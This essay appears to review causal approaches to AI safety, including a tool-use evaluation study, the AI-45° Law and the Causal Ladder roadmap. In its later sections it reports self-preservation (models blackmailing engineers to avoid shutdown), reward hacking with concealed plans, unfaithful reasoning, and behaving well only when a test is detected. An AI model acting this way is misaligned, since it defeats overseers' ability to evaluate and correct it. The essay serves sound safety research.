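The broadest intervention switches the tool off and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Across six openly available models and five benchmarks, the tool changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +21.3 percentage points. This intervention measures the tool's total effect and cannot separate the intended route from the shortcut.

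The next intervention lets the model call the tool but replaces every crop with a random piece of the same picture. DeepEyes, one of the six, did just as well with the wrong crops. Two others, Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B, lost more than 60 points on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details. These drops overstate how much the two models needed the crops, because both often detected that something was wrong and kept calling the tool until they reached the limit of 12 calls without answering. When Wang and colleagues made them answer at that point, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, but Mini-o3's rose only from 23.6% to 36.6%.

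The finest intervention changes a single crop. Before and after it, the researchers measure the correct option's *lead*, which is the probability the model gives to that option minus the probability it gives to the strongest wrong one. They do this once with the real crop and once with a random crop, keeping the preceding text and the tool call identical. *Visual Evidence Gain* (VEG) is the difference:

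VEG = (lead after real crop − lead before) − (lead after random crop − lead before)

The lead before the call and the effect of merely making the call both cancel out, leaving the contribution of the picture. With DeepEyes, a real crop raised the lead by 0.412 on average and a random crop raised it by 0.359, so nearly nine-tenths of the apparent benefit did not depend on looking in the right place.

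| Results on V* | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool (%) | 83.3 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| Accuracy with the tool (%) | 83.3 | 87.8 | 91.1 |
| Accuracy with random crops (%) | 83.8 | 23.6 | 30.4 |
| Average VEG per call | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Runs without a tool call (%) | 19.4 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| "Calling Without Looking" (%) | 72.8 | 34.6 | 70.7 |
| "Looking Without Planning" (%) | 0.0 | 9.9 | 3.1 |
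| "Calibrated" runs (%) | 7.9 | 45.0 | 20.9 |

The last four rows group the model's runs, or attempts at individual questions. In "Calling Without Looking", the lead was already above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. In "Looking Without Planning", at least one crop helped, but the model continued after its lead had passed 0.95 or used up all its calls. The remaining runs with tool calls are "Calibrated". For Qwen3-VL-8B, the calibrated runs contributed 7.6 points, and the slightly negative contributions of the other groups brought the tool's overall benefit down to 6.9. For Mini-o3, the calibrated runs contributed 3.3 of the 5.5 points.

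Wang and colleagues conclude that an overall gain in accuracy can hide much pointless tool use. The evidence for this is good, but their classification makes the pattern look neater than it is. VEG measures movement towards the *correct* answer, so a run can only count as calibrated if a crop helped, and it is unsurprising that the benefit is concentrated in those runs. A crop that badly misled the model also has a VEG below 0.01, so the run is classed as "Calling Without Looking" even though the crop influenced the model. This matters for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose average VEG was −0.20 in runs that ended in a wrong answer.

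Wang and colleagues say the likely cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, because the model gets the same reward whether or not it used the evidence. They have not tested this, and doing so would require training models that differ only in how they are rewarded. The PPO and GRPO training in CauGym used much the same kind of reward, and nobody checked whether the model's written steps produced its answers.

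Causal methods are better justified here than in the work on photographs, because the researchers control the program. They know where the crop enters and can set it to whatever they like. They can also return the model to exactly the same point and try a different crop, whereas a student can't go back and revise for an exam that has already happened. However, VEG requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide, and the study covers only one kind of tool.

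### Changing what happens inside

Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal activity, as in mechanistic interpretability. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this with "self-consciousness" in *From Imitation to Introspection*, another study with Lu as corresponding author. They define it functionally, as the ability to make information available for recall, decisions and reports, and to monitor one's own computations. The definition does not depend on whether a model has experiences.

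They divide self-consciousness into ten concepts, including belief, intention, deception and knowing what one does not know. They define these using *structural causal games*, which add agents' decisions and payoffs to structural causal models. For example, an agent believes a statement if the statement affects its decisions and the agent acts as it would after observing that the statement was true. The tests were multiple-choice questions adapted from existing datasets, and some are only loosely related to the definitions. The best of ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 26.5 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

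Simple classifiers could often predict from the internal activity of four models whether an answer was correct, especially in the middle layers. Chen, Yu and colleagues pushed the activity of three models in the direction associated with correct answers. Small pushes sometimes helped, but most brought no improvement and strong ones often did harm. In one model, accuracy on belief and intention fell to zero at some settings. Further training worked better, improving an 8-billion-parameter model on belief and planning. Reading a concept from a network's activity shows only an association, and in these experiments it rarely gave the researchers a reliable way to control the model's behaviour.

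## How did the causal view become a plan for AGI safety, and how does it differ from mainstream alignment?

In December 2024, two months after the study of self-consciousness in language models, Lu published *Towards AI-45° Law* with Yang and two other colleagues. It is a roadmap to safe AGI that depends on people being able to trace and change what a model is doing. They took its structure from Pearl's ladder of causation and most of its methods from *alignment* research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. That field had developed these methods largely without structural causal models.

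### The AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented the AI-45° Law at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. The name refers to a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. According to *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both 'smart' and trustworthy"; Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2024), Zhou said that capability was growing exponentially, while work on safety was piecemeal and usually came afterwards. Under the law, balanced development would roughly follow the 45° line. Short departures are acceptable, but staying below the line for long is dangerous, and staying above it for long holds back development and industrial use.

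Yang and colleagues add two kinds of boundary below the line. "Red lines" mark irreversible catastrophe, and the roadmap lists five such dangers: AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks, or deceives. "Yellow lines" are early warnings, and a model that crosses one needs more rigorous testing and safeguards.

The "law" is a recommendation, and it is loose because capability and safety have no common unit. Rescaling either axis changes the angle of every path on the graph, so two people could agree on all of a model's test results and still disagree about whether it lies below the line. The general advice that safety should keep pace with capability does not need such precision.

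The law also does not require causality, so someone could accept the law and reject the causal plan. Zhou said that there might be several technical routes to balance, and that the laboratory was exploring one centered on causality.

It is hard to tell how much of either is Lu's. Lu is the second of the roadmap's four authors and Zhou is the corresponding author, but the roadmap doesn't state who contributed what. It cites three of Lu's 2024 papers as examples of methods, so Lu's research contributed to the plan, but this doesn't show that Lu designed it. Lu has at least promoted it. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), an admiring article about the laboratory, reports that Lu shared the framework at a conference in Singapore in April 2025.

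### Three layers of safety methods

Yang and colleagues call their plan the *Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI*. They match each of its three layers to one of Pearl's rungs.

The *Approximate Alignment Layer* corresponds to association and the question "What is it?" Its methods fit a model to data that reflect human values. One is supervised fine-tuning, the imitation training used in CauGym. Another is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private information or errors, without harming the model's other abilities.

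The *Intervenable Layer* corresponds to intervention and the question, "What will happen if X is intervened on?" At this layer, people or other AI systems act on the model and give it feedback. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it to handle them. This layer also includes mechanistic interpretability, which involves intervening on a model's internal components.

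The plan also aims to give operators control here, because they can only correct a model's reasoning if it proceeds in steps they can trace and verify. For example, a medical AI might note that a patient has no allergy to penicillin and then recommend penicillin. If a doctor who knows the patient is allergic corrects the note, the recommendation should change. Yang and colleagues think such reasoning requires new kinds of model, since today's networks are too opaque.

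Correcting a written reasoning step will change a model's answer only if that step was one of the answer's causes. The study of visual tool use found that a model may barely depend on the picture it has asked for, and the same can happen with written reasoning. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) describe models that presented a logical argument for an answer they had chosen because of a hint, such as noticing that the correct option was always B. Correcting that argument would change the explanation but not the answer. Controlling a model through its reasoning steps therefore requires that those steps cause its answer, which researchers could test by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues do not explain how to build a model that would pass this test.

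The *Reflectable Layer* corresponds to counterfactuals, which are questions such as "What would have happened if a different choice had been made?" At this layer, the AI system is supposed to examine its own decisions. It might use a *world model*, a mathematical representation of how its actions affect its surroundings, to predict the results of an action before taking it. *Counterfactual interpretability* traces a decision to its causes by identifying what would have changed it. In *value reflection*, the system considers which values are worth pursuing and refines its understanding of what people want. Yang and colleagues expect this to bring the system closer to human values, but a system that can reconsider its values could also move away from human ones.

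The roadmap also defines five levels of trustworthiness. At the *perception* level, a system gathers and interprets information accurately. At the *reasoning* level, it thinks in transparent, checkable steps. At the *decision-making* level, it makes choices that people can understand and endorse, especially when acting in the physical world. At the *autonomy* level, it stays within ethical limits when working alone, and at the *collaboration* level, it also does so when working with people and other AI systems. The higher levels rely more on the Reflectable Layer. Yang and colleagues put the Llama 3 and Qwen models of 2024 on the perception level, even with RLHF, and OpenAI's o1-preview on the reasoning level, because it did some checking of safety policies as it reasoned. They give no measurements for these placements, so it is unclear where a newer model would go.

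### How far the comparison with Pearl's ladder goes

Pearl's rungs classify questions about a system, such as a school, while the roadmap's layers classify methods for making AI safe. It is not obvious that the methods should follow the same order as the questions.

Pearl's order has a mathematical basis. As *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) explains, answering a question on one rung requires information from the rungs below. That information is not enough by itself, which is why the school's records could not show which of two rival models of revision was right. Yang and colleagues offer no comparable result about safety. They do not identify anything that RLHF can achieve but fine-tuning on good enough examples cannot.

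Some methods also seem to be on the wrong layer. Fine-tuning changes a model's internal weights, so it is as much an intervention on the model as RLHF is. Unlearning tries to produce the model that developers would have had without using certain data, which makes it counterfactual. Yet the roadmap puts both on the bottom layer. It also cites Lu and others' study of self-consciousness as an example of both mechanistic interpretability on the second layer and world models on the third.

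RLHF is the hardest method to place on Pearl's ladder. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that systems trained only on observational data are provably confined to the first rung, and that virtually all current language models are such systems. RLHF counts against the second claim, because the model gives answers and receives rewards for them, so it learns from the consequences of its actions as well as from observation. But it experiments only with which of its own answers earn rewards, and this is a small part of what Pearl meant by intervention.

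The people who use RLHF don't need a causal model of the AI system either. The training algorithm adjusts a huge number of weights in whatever direction raises the reward. A school could similarly improve its results by giving more hours to the teachers whose classes did best, without learning what those teachers did differently. RLHF can therefore change a model a great deal even when nobody can say what a particular intervention will do, which is the question this layer is about.

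The laboratory has twice changed where it places such methods. In July 2024, Zhou put training on human preferences in the first stage. The December roadmap put RLHF on the second layer. In September 2025, *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on which Lu was the fourth of five authors, moved it back to the first level and called such alignment "static and correlation-based". These changes suggest that the boundaries do not follow from causal theory.

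Yang and colleagues could reply that they wrote a position paper. They describe the ladder as a taxonomy and leave its validation to future work, and a taxonomy can be useful without a causal graph, theorem or experiment. This one draws attention to a real gap, since Zhou judged in 2024 that most safety work was still in the first stage. It encourages researchers to study how a model reaches its decisions as well as to train it to make better ones. But classifying methods can't show that they work because of causality. Evidence for that could be, for example, a finding that higher-layer methods keep a model safe when conditions change in ways that make lower-layer methods fail.

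### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

The ladder mostly incorporates mainstream alignment, including RLHF, oversight and interpretability. The disagreement is about what these methods lack. If Lu's general criticism of machine learning applies here, alignment training would be expected to teach a model patterns that hold in the training examples but fail elsewhere.

Some evidence from 2026 fits this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) followed up an earlier study by the AI company Anthropic in which models faced fictional ethical dilemmas and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older versions of Anthropic's model Claude on cases resembling the test improved their scores on it, but separate audits showed no such gain. Similarly, a program that recognises cows by the grass under them can do well on pictures like those it was trained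 on but fail on others.

Other training carried over much better. Kutasov and colleagues taught a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although the test situations were quite different. It also helped to train on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This was ordinary training on better-chosen material, with no causal graph. The "why" in the paper's title refers to reasons for acting well, and a model can learn those without learning anything new about cause and effect in the world.

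So the first layer of the ladder does have its supposed weakness, at least some of the time, but developers can reduce it by choosing better training material, without moving up the ladder. The second layer has problems too. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues' research goals for mechanistic interpretability still included finding techniques that work at scale and that detect and correct flaws better than methods that never look inside a model.

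### Gaming rewards and noticing tests

Two of the most worrying failures in current models are hard to explain as reliance on spurious correlations. One is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that found flaws in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

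The developer sees a correlation that broke down, because passing the tests no longer meant solving the problem. But the system used a real causal relationship, since exploiting a flaw in the tests does cause a high score. A system with a better causal model of its situation would find more of these flaws. Bengio and colleagues treat reward hacking as a problem of *specification*, meaning that the developers have rewarded something slightly different from what they want, and the system's knowledge of causes does not correct that.

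Causal knowledge on the developers' part might. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the theorem about robust agents, set out a way to use it with other colleagues in *Agent Incentives* (2021). They draw a causal graph that includes the system's decision and its reward. Suppose a program chooses which posts to show people and earns a reward for clicks:

posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

The program can increase its reward by changing users' opinions, because a path runs from its decision through their opinions to its reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, a graph allows this kind of incentive exactly when it contains such a path. The developers can remove the path by rewarding *predicted* clicks, calculated from users' earlier opinions. The program may still change opinions by accident, but doing so no longer increases its reward.

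This is a more definite use of causality than anything in the Causal Ladder, because it lets a developer choose between designs before training the system. But it depends on a correct graph, and a system can exploit a route that the developers left out, as the programming system did. The analysis also assumes that the system pursues the reward in the graph, although a trained network may have learned some other goal.

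The other failure is that a model may behave well only when it detects a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes behaviour that undermines oversight as a major practical challenge for safety testing, and calls for evaluations that still work when a model detects them. A model can behave this way without being confused about causes, because developers correct the bad behaviour they see, so being watched does affect what happens next. Better causal reasoning could make the model better at detecting when it is being watched.

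Causal experiments on the model are more promising. Researchers can give it the same task with and without signs of a test and compare its behaviour, much as Wang and colleagues compared real and random crops. This becomes difficult when the model can detect that the supposedly real version is also a test. Researchers can then try to suppress the internal activity that represents being tested. If the model behaves worse afterwards, and suppressing other activity at random does not have the same effect, its good behaviour probably depended on that representation. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda names Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his team's turn towards practical safety problems.

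### Using causes to manage conflicts

*Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Lu's former supervisor Schölkopf, makes a different case for causality. It starts from the fact that the parts of trustworthiness can conflict. Protecting privacy, for example, often means adding random noise to data or to the training process, which makes a model less accurate. The loss can be greatest for minority groups, so protecting privacy may also make the model less fair.

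They argue that a causal graph can soften such conflicts by showing which relationships to disturb and which to preserve. Noise could then hide a person's ethnicity with less damage to the information a prediction needs. They also discuss COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and more often classed Black defendants as high-risk. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will record more offences there, even when residents behave no differently from people elsewhere. A model that accounts for this could be fairer and more accurate, whereas forcing equal scores across groups might discard useful information.

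They would also adapt RLHF so that the models that score answers control for particular confounders or spurious correlations. If human judges tend to favour long answers, for instance, the scoring could correct for length. This would build causal modelling into a mainstream method, whereas Yang and colleagues only assign RLHF to a causal layer.

Binkyte and colleagues concede that causal graphs are hard to obtain and that the experts who draw them can be subjective. They also acknowledge that a single internal feature of a language model may mix several meanings, which makes it hard to treat as one variable. Some conflicts are about values, because people can agree that one thing causes another and still disagree about whether it is fair to use that cause in a decision. Causal analysis only clarifies such disagreements. They also consider that large models may acquire causal knowledge through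 training alone, as the work of Richens and Everitt suggests, but answer that this is "neither guaranteed nor controllable". That is a reasonable argument for building in causal knowledge where it exists, though it applies better to a program that judges defendants using a few dozen variables than to an AGI.

### Causality in Lu's later joint work

Causality has a smaller role in the safety plans Lu signed after the roadmap. Sun and colleagues still describe their 2025 framework as an extension of the causal ladder, but its central idea, which they call "safe-by-coevolution", is that an AI system should develop something like an immune system. A fast model screens inputs and outputs for known threats and passes difficult cases to a slower model that reasons about them. A "safety wind tunnel" keeps attacking both models, which learn from their failures. If the system crosses a red line, its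 developers halt it and rebuild it from an earlier version they trust.

The ladder's three layers have become five levels, with *alignment* and *intervention* now followed by three kinds of reflection. In the first kind, the system imitates safe behaviour and anticipates risks. In the second, its safeguards adapt as it meets new conditions, and in the third, it can prove mathematically that its safeguards work. Causal reasoning is one of several ways to keep the system's adaptation on course, alongside counterfactual evaluation and reflection on goals.

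It plays no part in the paper's main theoretical argument. Let M be the set of safe systems, A_t the system at time t, and C the process that updates it. Sun and colleagues make two assumptions:

A_t0 is in M for some starting time t0

if A_t is in M, then A_(t+1) = C(A_t) is also in M

It follows by induction that the system stays safe for ever. The logic is sound, but nearly all the difficulty is in the second assumption, which supposes that developers already have a way to make a system more capable without ever making it unsafe.

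Lu was also one of many contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, which mentions causality only in passing. Bengio and colleagues mention diagrams of how accidents might unfold, probabilistic causal models as a way to predict an AI system's effects on the world, and research into how training causes a model's behaviour. Because so many people had to agree on the document, it is weak evidence of what any one of them believes. Zhou was on the steering committee of the 2026 edition, but Lu is not listed as a contributor.

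Lu still works on causality. The online bibliography of Lu's papers includes *CauSight* (December 2025), on discovering causal relations in pictures, and *CauScientist* (January 2026), on teaching language models to follow the data when they look for causes. It also lists recent safety papers whose titles don't mention causality, including one on *Adversarial Preference Learning*. Training on preferences is the kind of alignment that Sun and colleagues call correlation-based.
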